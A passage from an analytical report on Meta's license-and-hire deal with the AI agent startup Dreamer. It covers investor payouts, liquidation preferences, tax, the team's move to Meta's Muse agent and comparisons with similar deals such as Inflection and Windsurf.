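The board can also buy back shares. This is more flexible because the company can buy only the investors' shares, at an agreed price, while the founders and staff keep theirs. Investors in license-and-hire deals may be paid by either method, according to *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026), a law review article that uses "pracquisition" for such deals.

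Finally, the board can wind the company up by settling its debts, sharing out the remaining money and dissolving it. Dreamer was reportedly still a legal entity when the deal became public, so a payment at that point would have had to be a dividend or a buyback. It could still have wound itself up later.

The choice affects the investors' tax. People who sell shares normally pay tax only on their gain. But the tax authorities treat a buyback as a dividend if it fails certain tests, and the shareholder then can't deduct what the shares cost, as Nixon Peabody's *When a Stock Redemption Is Not What You Think It Is* (2026) explains. Suppose someone invested $100,000 in a startup and received $110,000 in a buyback. The taxable amount is $10,000 if the buyback counts as a sale, but could be as high as $110,000 if it counts as a dividend, depending on the company's profits. An investor who sells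 every share normally passes the tests. A buyback of the same fraction of everyone's shares normally fails because, like a dividend, it leaves ownership unchanged.

### When investors are paid first

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold ordinary ones. Preferred shares come with a liquidation preference, a right to be paid a set amount before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold or wound up. In the usual version, investors get either the price they paid or what they would receive if they converted to ordinary shares and split the money with everyone else, whichever is more.

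Hutchinson says that a preference equal to the original investment is standard and that higher ones are unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) also calls that amount typical, but gives examples of larger preferences, from 1.5 to 2 times the investment.

The preference applies only if something triggers it. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American trade body for venture investors, publishes model contracts that many startup lawyers use as a starting point. In the September 2023 version of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, its model charter, the triggers are:

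- winding up the company
- a merger that leaves the existing shareholders without a majority
- a sale, "exclusive license or other disposition" of all or substantially all of the company's assets.

The list does not include a non-exclusive licence. A company that grants one still owns its technology and can license it again, so it is hard to argue that the company has disposed of anything.

An investor's lawyer could still try to argue that the deal triggers the clause. The clause covers a "series of related transactions", and a company that licenses its technology on the same day that its whole staff leaves has little business left. But employees are not assets that a company can sell, and they were free to resign. The argument would be stronger under alternative wording that NVCA suggests in a footnote, which covers the company's "business or assets". NVCA wrote it for a different problem,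 the sale of a business without its patents or code. In Hutchinson's view, a license-and-hire deal would not usually trigger the standard clauses.

If Meta had taken an exclusive licence to everything Dreamer owned, a charter like NVCA's would have given the investors a timetable for payment as well as a preference. Dreamer would have had 90 days to dissolve. If it had not, the investors could have demanded by day 120 that it use the money to buy back their shares. Payment would have been due on day 150, or August 20, 2026, counting from March 23.

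Dreamer's own charter may have had different terms. If Dreamer is a Delaware corporation, as most venture-backed startups are, the state has the charter on file and anyone can order a copy. Ordering one would be a cheap way to check much of what follows.

NVCA's latest revision, announced in October 2025, updated five model documents, including the charter. It probably makes no difference to the Dreamer deal. *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, covers investments paid in stages, national-security rules and company policies, but does not mention license-and-hire deals. Dreamer had also raised its money almost a year before the revision.

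*The Death of the "Backdoor" Exit* (2026), which EquityZen published eight days after the Dreamer deal, says some investors have started to protect themselves through company charters. It describes charters that treat a technology licence combined with a transfer of key staff as a sale. Others require a separate vote of the preferred shareholders if executives would receive more than a set share of the total, such as 20%. EquityZen names no company that has adopted either clause, and it runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, so such clauses would reassure its buyers. Its claim that they are spreading needs better evidence. A seed round from November 2024 is unlikely to have included them.

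### What investors could block

Dreamer's investors therefore probably had no contractual right to be paid first out of Meta's fee, but they could still have made the deal very awkward.

NVCA's model charter requires the preferred shareholders' consent, with a few exceptions, before a company pays a dividend or buys back shares. The founders could have signed the licence and left for Meta, but they could not have paid the fee out to themselves as shareholders without the investors' consent. This vote protects investors better than a board seat does, because shareholders may generally vote in their own interests, while a director they appointed has a duty to all the shareholders.

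Board approval matters for the hiring too. The model investors' rights agreement, NVCA (2025), requires a company to get its board's approval before waiving employees' confidentiality agreements or changing the terms of their restricted stock. Meta presumably wanted some assurance that Dreamer would not enforce the confidentiality agreements against the staff joining Meta.

An optional clause in the same document requires the company to give the investors' lawyer every draft of a sale agreement, including the pay agreements for executives. NVCA explains that investors sometimes find "their interests are not perfectly aligned with those of management". The clause applies only to a sale of the company, so in a license-and-hire deal that isn't legally a sale, investors with this contract might have to approve the payout without a right to see what the founders were getting from the larger firm.

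Hutchinson argues that larger firms include a licence partly to buy off investors' claims that the founders and directors failed in their duties to shareholders. The licence fee lets the board defend the deal as a real sale of rights to the technology, and it gives investors a payment they could lose by suing.

### An illustration using Dreamer's seed round

This illustrative example uses the $56 million investment and the $500 million valuation from the 2024 round, and everything else is an assumption. The research firm Sacra describes the valuation as post-money, meaning it includes the new investment, so the seed investors would own 11.2% of the company. In this example, there were no other preferred shares, and the founders and staff owned the remaining 88.8%.

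With an ordinary preference, the investors receive the first $56 million. They get nothing more until the total passes $500 million, the point at which 11.2% of it is worth more than $56 million. At $550 million they would convert their shares and receive $61.6 million, or 1.1 times their investment.

Investors would do better with participating preferred shares, which pay the preference and then a share of what remains. WilmerHale's *How liquidation preferences work* gives an example in which investors with a $4 million preference and half the company receive $4.5 million of a $5 million total, leaving $500,000 for the ordinary shareholders.

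If the company paid a dividend and no preference applied, the investors would do much worse. One version of NVCA's dividend clause gives preferred shares the same dividend as the ordinary shares they could convert into, so the investors would get 11.2 cents of every dollar.

| Distributable proceeds | Investors receive: ordinary preference | Investors receive: participating preference | Investors receive: equal dividend, no preference |
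|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | $4.5 million |
| $100 million | $56 million | $60.9 million | $11.2 million |
| $300 million | $56 million | $83.3 million | $33.6 million |
| $500 million | $56 million | $105.7 million | $56 million |
| $550 million | $61.6 million | $111.3 million | $61.6 million |

The $500 million threshold may be too high, because it counts every share in the company. Startups usually make founders and employees earn their shares over about four years, and can buy back the unearned shares cheaply when someone leaves. Only 16 months had passed since the seed round. If the founders and staff had earned a third of their shares and Dreamer bought back the rest for almost nothing, the investors would own about 27% of the remaining shares, and the threshold would fall to about $204 million. The board could also have let people keep their unearned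 shares, which would leave the threshold at $500 million.

### Why the investors might have made a profit

If the investors did get more than $56 million, there are three main explanations.

Meta may have paid an enormous fee, but this seems unlikely. If Dreamer had $30 million in the bank and paid 21% tax on the whole fee, it would have needed a fee of about $595 million to pass the $500 million threshold, or about $220 million to pass the lower one. Meta could afford either, having agreed to pay more than $2 billion for Manus. But Manus was an established company that Meta bought outright, while Dreamer had about 17 employees and a month-old beta, and the licence was reportedly non-exclusive. A source who knew of a fee that large would also have had bigger news to give Bloomberg than the investors' profit.

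Dreamer's investors may have had better terms than usual. With participating shares, they would receive $61.6 million once distributable proceeds reached $106 million. Cumulative dividends would have a similar effect. According to Carta's *Equity rights and liquidation preferences*, these build up each year whether or not the company pays them, and normally add to the preference when the company is sold. At 8% a year, a rate NVCA uses as an example, a $56 million preference would have grown to about $62 million by the time of the deal.

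But the founders were probably in a good position to refuse such terms. Before they had a product, they had raised money from two large funds and a group of well-known individuals, at a reported valuation of half a billion dollars. Investors mostly get unusual protection from companies that have trouble raising money. Even very generous preferences would have applied only if something triggered them, and a non-exclusive licence probably didn't.

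The most likely explanation is that the investors negotiated a premium. The founders needed their consent to distribute the money, Meta wanted to avoid a lawsuit, and everyone involved might want to do business again. A buyback at slightly more than the original price would have suited all of them. It would also fit the source's vague wording, but so would a much larger profit.

### How unspent cash lowers the fee

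A small premium need not have cost Meta very much, because Dreamer could have used its own cash for part of it. Continuing the illustration, a return of 1.1 times the investment takes $61.6 million. If Dreamer had $30 million left, it needed another $31.6 million after tax. A $40 million fee, taxed at 21%, leaves exactly that:

$30 million + (79% × $40 million) = $61.6 million

With no cash left, Dreamer would have needed a fee of about $78 million. Each $10 million in the bank would have lowered that fee by about $12.7 million.

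The $30 million figure is a reasonable guess. Dreamer's staff had worked at most about 21 person-years by the time its beta opened. Even at $1 million per person-year, staff costs would have left $35 million for everything else, including AI models, computing and payments to people who built tools. Dreamer may well have had more than $30 million.

The tax estimate is probably too high. If Dreamer had spent $26 million of the seed money and could deduct all of it, the necessary fee would fall to about $33 million. State tax, debts and legal costs would raise it.

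The largest assumption is that the ordinary shareholders, the founders and staff, got nothing. If a standard liquidation preference had applied to the $61.6 million, the investors would have received $56 million and the founders and staff $5.6 million. For the investors to get it all, the founders and staff had to give up their $5.6 million. If the board had wanted to pay them $20 million on top of the investors' return, Meta would have had to pay a fee of about $65 million instead of $40 million.

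The illustration also shows why investors might accept far less than the $500 million valuation implied. If the founders and staff had simply resigned, the investors could have wound up the company and taken the remaining $30 million under their preference, recovering about 54% of their money plus whatever they could get for software that nobody at the company could maintain. $61.6 million is a good offer compared with that, but a disappointment compared with CapitalG's hope in 2024 that Dreamer would become the Android of AI agents.

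The speed of the return also matters. Getting back 1.1 times the investment after 16 months is a return of about 7.5% a year, while 1.5 times would be about 36%. Hutchinson notes that venture funds often care more about the annual rate than the multiple, and that a fund may be able to reinvest money it gets back early. She thinks late investors do worst in these deals because they paid the highest price. Dreamer's only known round was a seed round, but its price was closer to what late investors usually pay.

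### Meta's pay in place of Dreamer shares

The founders and staff could accept less for their Dreamer shares if Meta paid them in another way. Salaries, signing bonuses and stock from the hiring company don't pass through the startup, so investors' liquidation preferences don't apply to them. New employees normally receive the stock in instalments over several years.

For Meta, stock paid over time has an advantage over a larger licence fee because it gives the hired staff a reason to stay. Those who leave early lose the stock they haven't yet received, whereas employees who leave after a startup is sold usually keep what they were paid for shares they had fully earned.

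The employees may pay more tax than they would have if Meta had bought Dreamer. Hutchinson cites the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky, who found in 2013 that tax was one reason large firms bought startups for their staff instead of just hiring them. Payment for shares normally counts as a capital gain, while salary and stock awards count as wages. The top federal rate is 20% on long-term gains and 37% on wages, before some smaller taxes. Meta might have had to pay the Dreamer team more to make up the difference.

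This way of paying people can set the founders against the investors. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that three founders each own 15% of the startup and that Meta has another $10 million to spend. If Meta puts it into their pay, each founder gets about $3.3 million before tax. If Meta adds it to the licence fee, the result depends on how much the startup already has to distribute:

- **Below $56 million:** the founders get nothing, because the whole increase goes to the investors under their preference.
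- **Between $56 million and $500 million:** the investors get nothing more. The $7.9 million left after tax goes to the ordinary shareholders, and each founder receives about $1.3 million.

The founders prefer higher pay in both cases. The investors want a higher fee in the first case, but in the second they have no financial reason to care unless they negotiated a premium. So the conflict is worst when the deal is small. The founders are also best placed to influence how Meta divides the money.

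Founders have reasons not to push this too far. They owe duties to the company if they are directors, and they may want these investors' money again. Coyle and Polsky found that in the earlier deals, Silicon Valley founders often wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. Hutchinson thinks that license-and-hire deals have damaged this custom but not ended it. She also thinks these deals are more efficient, because the larger firm spends more of its money on the people it wants. The investors could reply that they paid the team's salaries while it built the product that attracted Meta.

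Ordinary employees are in a weaker position than founders. Many have options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. As Carta explains, employees must earn their options and then use them to buy shares before they own any stock, so they may not receive a dividend. Employees often earn no options in their first year. The engineers who joined Dreamer after its January event would probably have had no shares by March, unless the company made an exception.

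For anyone who moved to Meta, a new stock award could make up for this. Employees who don't get a job at the larger firm are most at risk. In the Windsurf deal, Google hired the founders and a core team, and recent employees initially got nothing, according to Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*. Dreamer's employees probably avoided that outcome, since the whole team reportedly went to Meta.

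A former employee with shares would have had no such help. Ficus Kirkpatrick, the fourth founder named in 2024, had probably left before the deal. If he still held ordinary shares, he would have received nothing in the illustration with a $40 million fee, while his former colleagues started new jobs at Meta. He would have had the most reason to ask how Meta divided its money. The coverage does not show whether he kept any shares or what he received.

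### The backers, including Alexandr Wang

Nikesh Arora is the only backer other than Wang whom Bloomberg quoted. His remark about how unstable the AI market is for startups is an argument for taking an early offer, though he did not say that Dreamer's investors saw it that way. Sacra listed among Dreamer's risks that Google, Microsoft and Apple were building agents into their own operating systems, and that Apple could ban apps that control other apps. It also warned that developers would avoid a platform without users, and users would avoid one without good products. An investor who took these risks seriously might have been glad to get out with a small profit.

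Wang's position was more complicated because CapitalG had named him as one of eight individual backers in 2024, and by March 2026 he was in charge of the Meta division that hired the team. According to The Star, Singleton thanked Wang in his LinkedIn post about the deal for his help as they built the company. This suggests that Wang had done more than invest money.

These roles gave Wang conflicting interests. As an investor, he gained from a higher licence fee if it raised the payout to shareholders, but as a Meta executive he was supposed to get the team and the technology on good terms for Meta. The conflict could also have hurt Dreamer's other investors. If Wang knew as a backer how much cash Dreamer had left, or how worried its founders were, Meta could have used that information in the negotiations.

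His direct financial gain was probably small. The size of his investment is unknown, but the two lead funds would normally take most of a round like this. If he had invested $1 million and received 1.1 times that, he would have made $100,000, which is very little for the founder of Scale AI. A more plausible worry is that he favored a startup he already liked, run by people he knew, over other teams Meta could have hired. But that familiarity could also have helped Meta, since he had been able to watch the founders work for more than a year.

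Companies usually manage this kind of conflict by having the executive disclose the investment and letting someone else set the price. Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE both mention Wang's investment, but neither reports whether he recused himself or helped set the terms. Zuckerberg had seen the product and could have made the decision himself or assigned it to another executive.

Meta may never have to disclose Wang's interest in the deal. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive officer has a material interest, but they generally exempt an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company. Dreamer's seed investors together seem to have owned about 11%, so Wang's stake was almost certainly below 10%.

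## What became of the product, the company and the team

Dreamer's beta was about five weeks old when the team moved to Meta. It probably closed soon afterwards, but the evidence is indirect. The coverage of the deal doesn't include a closing date, what Dreamer told users about the agents and data on its servers, or whether it offered to export them.

### The beta and its users

One commentator declared soon after the deal that Dreamer was gone, but offered no evidence beyond the hiring. Aerolab, a studio that had built seven of Dreamer's first apps, was closer to the product. It had ended its account of that work with the line "Now the ecosystem gets to take it further." In a later update about the move to Meta, Aerolab said that thousands of people had built software "in that short window". The past tense suggests that Aerolab thought the beta was over, though it may have meant only the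 weeks before the deal.

A better reason to think the service closed is that it needed engineers to run it. Dreamer hosted every agent, and many of them called an outside AI model each time they ran. A company with no engineers could have kept paying the bills for a while, but it could not have safely run a service with access to people's email. Meta might have let the team keep the servers running for a few weeks to give users notice, but it had little reason to let them do so for much longer.

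Dreamer had a small following, which helps explain why a closure could have gone almost unnoticed. The company said it had thousands of users. On February 20 the product appeared on Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products, and placed seventh for the day with 140 votes and four comments, according to hunted.space, which tracks such launches. These low numbers don't contradict the company's claim, because Product Hunt mostly attracts technology enthusiasts and Dreamer still had a waiting list.

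Programmers could have saved part of their work by downloading an agent's code through Dreamer's developer kit. But the code depended on Dreamer's tools, databases and permission system, so it would not have run elsewhere without changes. For example, Singleton showed Latent Space an agent called Calendar Hero, which researched the people he was about to meet and produced a podcast every morning. Its downloaded code would have included the steps for making the podcast, but not the connections to a calendar and a podcast app.

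People without technical skills, the users Dreamer most wanted, could have done less with the code. Their best option was probably to keep the plain-English descriptions they had typed when asking Sidekick for an agent, because another company's coding agent could have worked from them.

What happened to users' data matters more, because some of it came from their email and bank accounts. A software licence does not by itself give the licensee any customer data, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Meta received any. Dreamer would still have had to follow its own privacy policy after the staff left. Users could cut off an agent's future access from their Google account settings, but that would not have deleted anything already on Dreamer's servers. It is unclear whether or when Dreamer deleted that data.

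### What Dreamer had promised its builders

The outside programmers who made tools for the platform could make a different complaint, that Dreamer was still asking them to put time into it in the week before the deal.

Singleton first spoke publicly about the payments to toolmakers in the podcast interview released on the Friday before the announcement. The payments went through Stripe Connect, a service companies use to pay third parties. He gave the example of Ski Bum, an outsider's tool that supplied live snow conditions at ski resorts. Some tools from partner companies, such as a web research tool from Parallel Web Systems, were expensive to run and cost extra. Agent builders could try those for free before deciding whether to pay. Singleton also launched Builders in Residence, the paid program for agent builders.

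Dreamer's contest offered $10,000 for the best tool built by April 15, 23 days after the deal. In a March 17 post on the contest and Dreamer's community work, Singleton said many good programmers were making such tools "purely for the love of it", with little to sustain the habit. The post also described Dreamer as "a place you belong to, not just a product you download".

The coverage does not mention a winner, a cancelled contest or any payment to a tool builder, so whether Dreamer kept these promises is unclear. Keeping most of them would have been cheap, since the prize was less than 0.02% of the seed round. Refusing to pay it would have damaged the founders' reputation with people they might want to work with again, and entrants who had already built something might have had a legal claim. If the platform closed before April 15, the obvious solution was to judge the entries already submitted.

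Tool builders were creditors for whatever they had earned, so Dreamer had to pay them before it distributed anything to shareholders. The sums were probably small after a few weeks of beta use. Once the platform closed, there would be no more use to pay for, so Dreamer could have kept the terms of its offer and still left the builders with almost nothing. The free trials would also have ended when the platform closed. Builders in Residence had been public for only three days and may never have taken anyone on.

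The larger loss was the time people had spent on a platform they expected to grow. Aerolab's designers and engineers spent three months on their seven apps. When Barra briefed them, he compared the job to making the first Super Nintendo games, which set a standard for every later developer on that console. Few later developers on Dreamer probably had time to meet the standard Aerolab set. Aerolab gained a portfolio piece and, by its own account, a faster way of working, but hobbyists who had built tools in the hope of usage payments gained less.

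### The remaining company

Very little public information has appeared since March about Dreamer, the legal entity that granted Meta the licence. The coverage includes no names of officers or directors after the deal, or of any licensee other than Meta.

Public filings could fill some of the gaps. Delaware corporations must file an annual report by March 1 that names their directors and an officer. If Dreamer is a Delaware corporation, its 2026 report was due three weeks before the deal, so the first report to show who runs the company after the deal is due on March 1, 2027. California requires companies that do business there to name their chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer, and it publishes those statements online. If the shareholders have already dissolved the company, Delaware should have a certificate of dissolution.

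Even without a product, Dreamer had to pay its tax and debts, distribute any money due to shareholders and deal with its users' remaining data. A founder could have stayed on as a director to do this, or the investors could have appointed someone. A director who also worked for Meta would have had a conflict of interest in any dispute between the two companies over the licence, because he would have owed duties to Dreamer while drawing a salary from Meta.

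The lack of a second licensee is weak evidence about the technology's value, because private companies often keep licences confidential and Dreamer may not have looked for other customers.

### Singleton's role at Meta

In March, Meta described the team's work in broad terms. Bloomberg reported that the new hires would work on "AI agents and associated projects" in the group under Wang.

By September, Singleton was vice president of engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). He had been at Meta for less than six months, and such a senior post suggests that Meta hired him to lead a large part of the division's engineering, not just his old team.

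The coverage does not give Barra's or Jitkoff's position, or show whether Singleton reports directly to Wang. It also does not show whether the other staff stayed together under Singleton. Meta could have hired the whole team and then spread its members across several projects.

The coverage names nobody from Dreamer who has since left Meta. The founders are probably still there, since their departures would likely have made the news, but engineers could have left without being reported.

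Some people also time their departures around a launch. The AI researcher Andrew Tulloch, who was not part of the Dreamer team, delayed leaving Meta until it had released its new models and Muse. Albergotti (2026) reported this in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* the day after the launch. Anyone from Dreamer who did the same would still have been at Meta in early September.

### What Dreamer contributed to Muse

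The Dreamer team most plausibly worked on Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026. People message it through its own app, the web or WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel and buy things, and Meta planned to add it to its smart glasses. At launch, it was free up to a weekly usage limit and, unlike Dreamer, had no waiting list.

Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. A separate program called Sentinel examines everything that leaves the machine. If a user asks Muse to email a restaurant about a private room, Muse can look up the restaurant and write the message inside the virtual machine. Sentinel lets the email through if the user has already allowed Muse to send this kind of email. Otherwise, it asks the user for approval.

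Sentinel sends that question directly to the user, bypassing the AI model, because a model misled by hostile text could describe a harmful action as harmless and the user might approve it. Muse also doesn't see the user's real passwords, and it pays with single-use card numbers from Stripe, so there is less for an attacker to steal.

These controls do not prevent Meta itself from looking inside users' virtual machines. Singleton told *Wired* that company policy forbids this but that it would be technically possible. According to SiliconANGLE, he said Meta would later offer a version in which users hold the encryption keys.

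At least one of Dreamer's founders, Singleton, probably contributed to Muse. He ran engineering for consumer products in the division that built it, and he explained its design and weaknesses to the press. These facts don't show which decisions were his. Another executive at the division, Tarek Sheasha, wrote Meta's account of the security system.

The Dreamer team joined Meta early enough to have made a real contribution to Muse, though perhaps too late to have come up with the original idea. Muse came out 24 weeks after the Dreamer deal, and Meta employees had first tried it under the name Hatch. In *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’*, Mann described it as a consumer version of OpenClaw, a popular agent that people install on their own computers, and reported that Meta hoped to begin internal tests by the end of June. If Meta kept to that schedule, the Dreamer team had about 14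 weeks to work on Hatch before testing began.

It is less clear when Meta started the project. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) calls it "long in development", which suggests that work had begun by March 23. On the day of the deal, Wang was already telling employees about always-on personal agents. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint in October that he had used OpenClaw as a martial arts coach, reviewing video from cameras in his gym, "before we even had Muse working". These accounts suggest that Meta knew roughly what it wanted and was modeling the project mainly on OpenClaw. The Dreamer team probably joined a project that was at least in planning.

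There is no direct evidence that Muse contains any of Dreamer's code. Muse and Dreamer's product both let users name their agent and choose its manner, and both check actions against the user's permissions before they go ahead. But any company building a personal agent is likely to want these features.

Dreamer had many small apps connected to chosen tools, whereas Muse is a single agent with its own computer and can use a browser much as a person would. SiliconANGLE's account of the launch mentions no public gallery like Dreamer's, where people could copy and alter each other's agents, and no payments to toolmakers, so the features that depended on a community of builders seem to have been absent from Muse at launch.

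Dreamer's idea that everyone should be able to create software may have survived in a different form. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Muse had written its own video-processing program to coach him, though he never saw any code. He expected everyone to end up writing a lot of code this way: "They're just not going to know that they're writing code." The Dreamer team may have encouraged this thinking, but the founders said he already shared the vision when they showed him their product.

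Meta says that it built Muse "from the ground up". The rest of Meta's sentence is about making the agent safe, private and widely available, so the phrase is better read as a claim about the company's priorities than as a denial that it used older code. Meta could say this in good faith even if Muse had some licensed parts.

On this evidence, Singleton very probably helped to shape Muse, and some of his former staff probably worked on it. Credits on patents or engineering posts could identify other contributors. Any reuse of Dreamer's code is a guess, and only someone who had seen both systems could confirm it or rule it out.

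### Whether the team is likely to stay

Research on startup acquisitions gives Meta some reason to worry about keeping the Dreamer team. For *Predictable Exodus*, J. Daniel Kim, a management professor at the Wharton School, used U.S. Census Bureau records that follow workers from one employer to the next. He compared people who joined larger firms when those firms bought the high-tech startups they worked for with similar people the same firms had hired in the ordinary way. About 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with about 12% of the ordinary hires.

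Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, while most acquired workers have no say in the sale. Some had joined a startup because they did not want to work for a large company. To test this, he used the behaviour of workers' peers to estimate how strongly the workers preferred startups, and found that those with the strongest preference were the most likely to leave.

The Dreamer staff fall somewhere between Kim's two groups. Meta did not buy their employer, so each of them could choose whether to accept a job at Meta. Anyone who refused would have to look for work elsewhere or stay at a company with no colleagues and probably no product. The founders had a real choice, but for an engineer who had joined only weeks earlier, after the January event, the deal may have felt more like an acquisition.

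Other factors should make people more likely to stay. The team moved with its leaders, and Singleton got a senior job. Meta probably paid part of their compensation in stock that they would lose by leaving early. Many of them had also worked at large companies before, so they knew what such a job was like, although they had chosen to leave one. According to Aerolab, the staff included people who had worked on the infrastructure behind Google's Search and Translate. Barra had previously worked at Meta.

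Kim's 33% may also overstate the risk for a team like this one, because it may include layoffs. A firm that buys a whole startup may lay off people it doesn't need, such as a second finance department, and employment records of this kind generally don't show whether a worker resigned or lost the job. Meta had no such reason to dismiss engineers it had sought out.

With only about 17 people, even a complete list of departures would not show clearly which of Kim's groups the team resembles. At the acquired workers' rate of 33%, five or six would leave in the first year, but there is about a one-in-seven chance that three or fewer would. At the ordinary rate of 12%, about two would leave, with about the same chance that four or more would. Their decisions would also not be independent, since several might follow a founder who left. The first year ends on March 23, 2027, so in December 2026 it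 is too early to make the comparison.

Kim also found that acquired workers who leave are more likely to start their own companies, some of which compete with the firm they left. Dreamer's structure would make that unusually easy. California would not enforce an ordinary non-compete clause against a founder who left Meta. If the reports of a non-exclusive licence are right, the founder could also ask the remaining company to license the same code that Meta uses, which the founder would already understand. Dreamer's right to license its technology to others could then become valuable again, if the company still exists and has not promised Meta that it would refuse such requests.

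## Comparison with other deals that combined hiring and licensing

In the roughly two years before Meta hired the Dreamer team, large AI firms made at least five well-known license-and-hire deals. Microsoft made one in March 2024 with Inflection AI, which ran a chatbot called Pi. Amazon made one that June with Adept, which was building agents to operate office software. Google made one in August with Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and another in July 2025 with Windsurf, the maker of an AI code editor. Nvidia made by far the largest deal that December, with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models.

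The firms published few of the terms. Most of the numbers below, like those for Dreamer, come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Groq's price, however, came from Alex Davis, whose investment firm had led Groq's latest funding round.

| Startup, larger firm and date | Reported payment | Type of licence | Who moved and who stayed | What investors received | What the remaining company did next |
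|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Non-exclusive | Two founders and most of the 70 staff moved | 1.5 times their money in the early round, 1.1 times in the later one | Turned from consumers to business customers |
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | Non-exclusive | The chief executive, other founders and part of the staff moved | Roughly their money back | Carried on with a smaller team |
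| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive | Two founders and about 30 others moved; about 100 stayed | About 2.5 times the 2023 share price | Kept its chatbots running and relied more on outside AI models |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive | Two founders and about 40 others moved; about 200 stayed | About four times their money, on one estimate | Sold itself to Cognition three days later |
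| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Non-exclusive | The founder, the president and about 90% of the staff moved | Payouts based on a $20 billion value, about three times the last valuation | Kept its cloud service running under its former finance chief |
| Dreamer and Meta, March 2026 | Not published | Non-exclusive, according to one person | The whole team of about 17, as far as is known | More than they invested, according to one person | Announced no new business |

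All five of the earlier licences were non-exclusive. That seems to be the normal term, which makes it easier to believe the one unnamed person who said Dreamer's licence was non-exclusive too. Meta may have valued the code highly even though such a licence would leave Dreamer free to license it to competitors, since Nvidia accepted the same condition in a $20 billion deal. Larger firms seem to ask for this kind of licence whatever they think of the technology.

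The payments differ far more than the licences. Microsoft paid about 16% of Inflection's last valuation, and Amazon paid about a third of Adept's. Google paid nearly twice Windsurf's last valuation and 2.7 times Character.AI's, and Nvidia paid 2.9 times Groq's. Investors in Inflection and Adept exited companies that had fallen well short of their valuations, while investors in the other three made a large profit.

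Dreamer looks more like Inflection and Adept. The unnamed person told Bloomberg only that backers would get back more than they had put in, which would be an unlikely description of a fourfold return. If Meta paid the same fraction of Dreamer's reported $500 million valuation as Microsoft paid of Inflection's and Amazon of Adept's, the total would be between $80 million and $165 million. That would give the investors a small profit even if Dreamer had spent all its cash. But two deals are too few for a reliable estimate, and Meta could have paid less and still given investors a profit if Dreamer had plenty of money left.

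Estimating Dreamer's price from the number of employees is even less reliable. Microsoft paid more than $9 million for each person it hired from Inflection, and Google paid about $57 million per person for Windsurf. At those rates, Dreamer's team of 17 would have cost from $160 million to almost $1 billion. The payments also had to cover investors who had put very different amounts into the startups, so there is no standard price per engineer to apply to Dreamer.

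### How Inflection repaid its investors

Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the most useful comparison for the payout, because reporters learned what each group of investors received. Microsoft announced on March 19, 2024, that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's three founders, along with most of its employees. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) compared the arrangement to an acqui-hire "but without an acquisition".

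The evidence for the payout to Inflection's investors is stronger than the evidence for Dreamer's. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes of The Information first reported Microsoft's $650 million payment to Inflection, citing one source involved in the transaction and another who knew how Inflection planned to repay its investors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, wrote publicly that all the investors would have a "good outcome", according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*.

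Microsoft paid about $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for Inflection's agreement to waive any legal rights over the mass hiring, the South China Morning Post reported. Meta probably wanted a similar waiver from Dreamer. Inflection's waiver made up less than 5% of Microsoft's total payment, which suggests that such an agreement need not cost much.

Microsoft and Inflection could divide the payment between the licence and the waiver more or less as they liked, so the $620 million licence fee doesn't show that Inflection's models were worth that much. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* explains that Microsoft planned to offer the models to customers of its Azure cloud service, but Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models. Inflection also needed a large sum to repay its backers.

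Those backers had invested $225 million in an early round and $1.3 billion in 2023, at a valuation of $4 billion. The early investors were to receive 1.5 times their money and the later ones 1.1 times. Together that comes to:

(1.5 × $225 million) + (1.1 × $1.3 billion) = about $1.77 billion

Microsoft's $650 million would have covered only 37% of the full payout to Inflection's investors. If every investor had taken that payout in cash, Inflection would have needed more than $1.1 billion of its own money, even before tax on the licence fee. It would have had that much only if it had spent no more than about $400 million of the $1.5 billion it had raised.

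That is possible because the later round was less than a year old, and the technology writer Siegler had guessed, before the terms came out, that Inflection still had much of the money. Inflection was also asking CoreWeave, its cloud computing supplier, for a partial refund. Alternatively, some investors may have taken less cash than the reported multiples imply. Microsoft, for example, had invested in both rounds and had little reason to pay Inflection money only to get part of it back.

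Most of what the investors received was therefore probably their own unspent money. The same could easily be true of Dreamer, which had also raised money fairly recently and had a small staff. A report that its backers made a profit could be true even if Meta's fee supplied less than half of the payout.

The two multiples also suggest that Inflection negotiated with its investors instead of paying an ordinary dividend. The early investors' multiple was about 36% higher than the later investors'. A dividend that pays every share equally would produce that result only if the share price had risen by about 36% between the two rounds. A rise that small is hard to believe for a company that raised almost six times as much in the second round. The parties more likely chose a modest profit for each group and calculated the payments from that. This supports the idea that Dreamer's investors also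 negotiated a premium, though Dreamer had only one known round, so its board had fewer groups to satisfy.

Hoffman also wrote that he expected "good future upside" for the investors, which makes sense only if they kept some interest in Inflection. His conflict of interest was similar to Alexandr Wang's in the Dreamer deal but probably larger, because he had co-founded Inflection and invested in it, and he sat on Microsoft's board. Wang had only invested in Dreamer, but he ran the Meta division hiring its staff.

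Inflection continued operating after the deal. Under a new chief executive, it shifted its focus from its consumer chatbot to selling AI software to companies, which needed far less computing than training ever larger models.

### Windsurf's staff and the sale to Cognition

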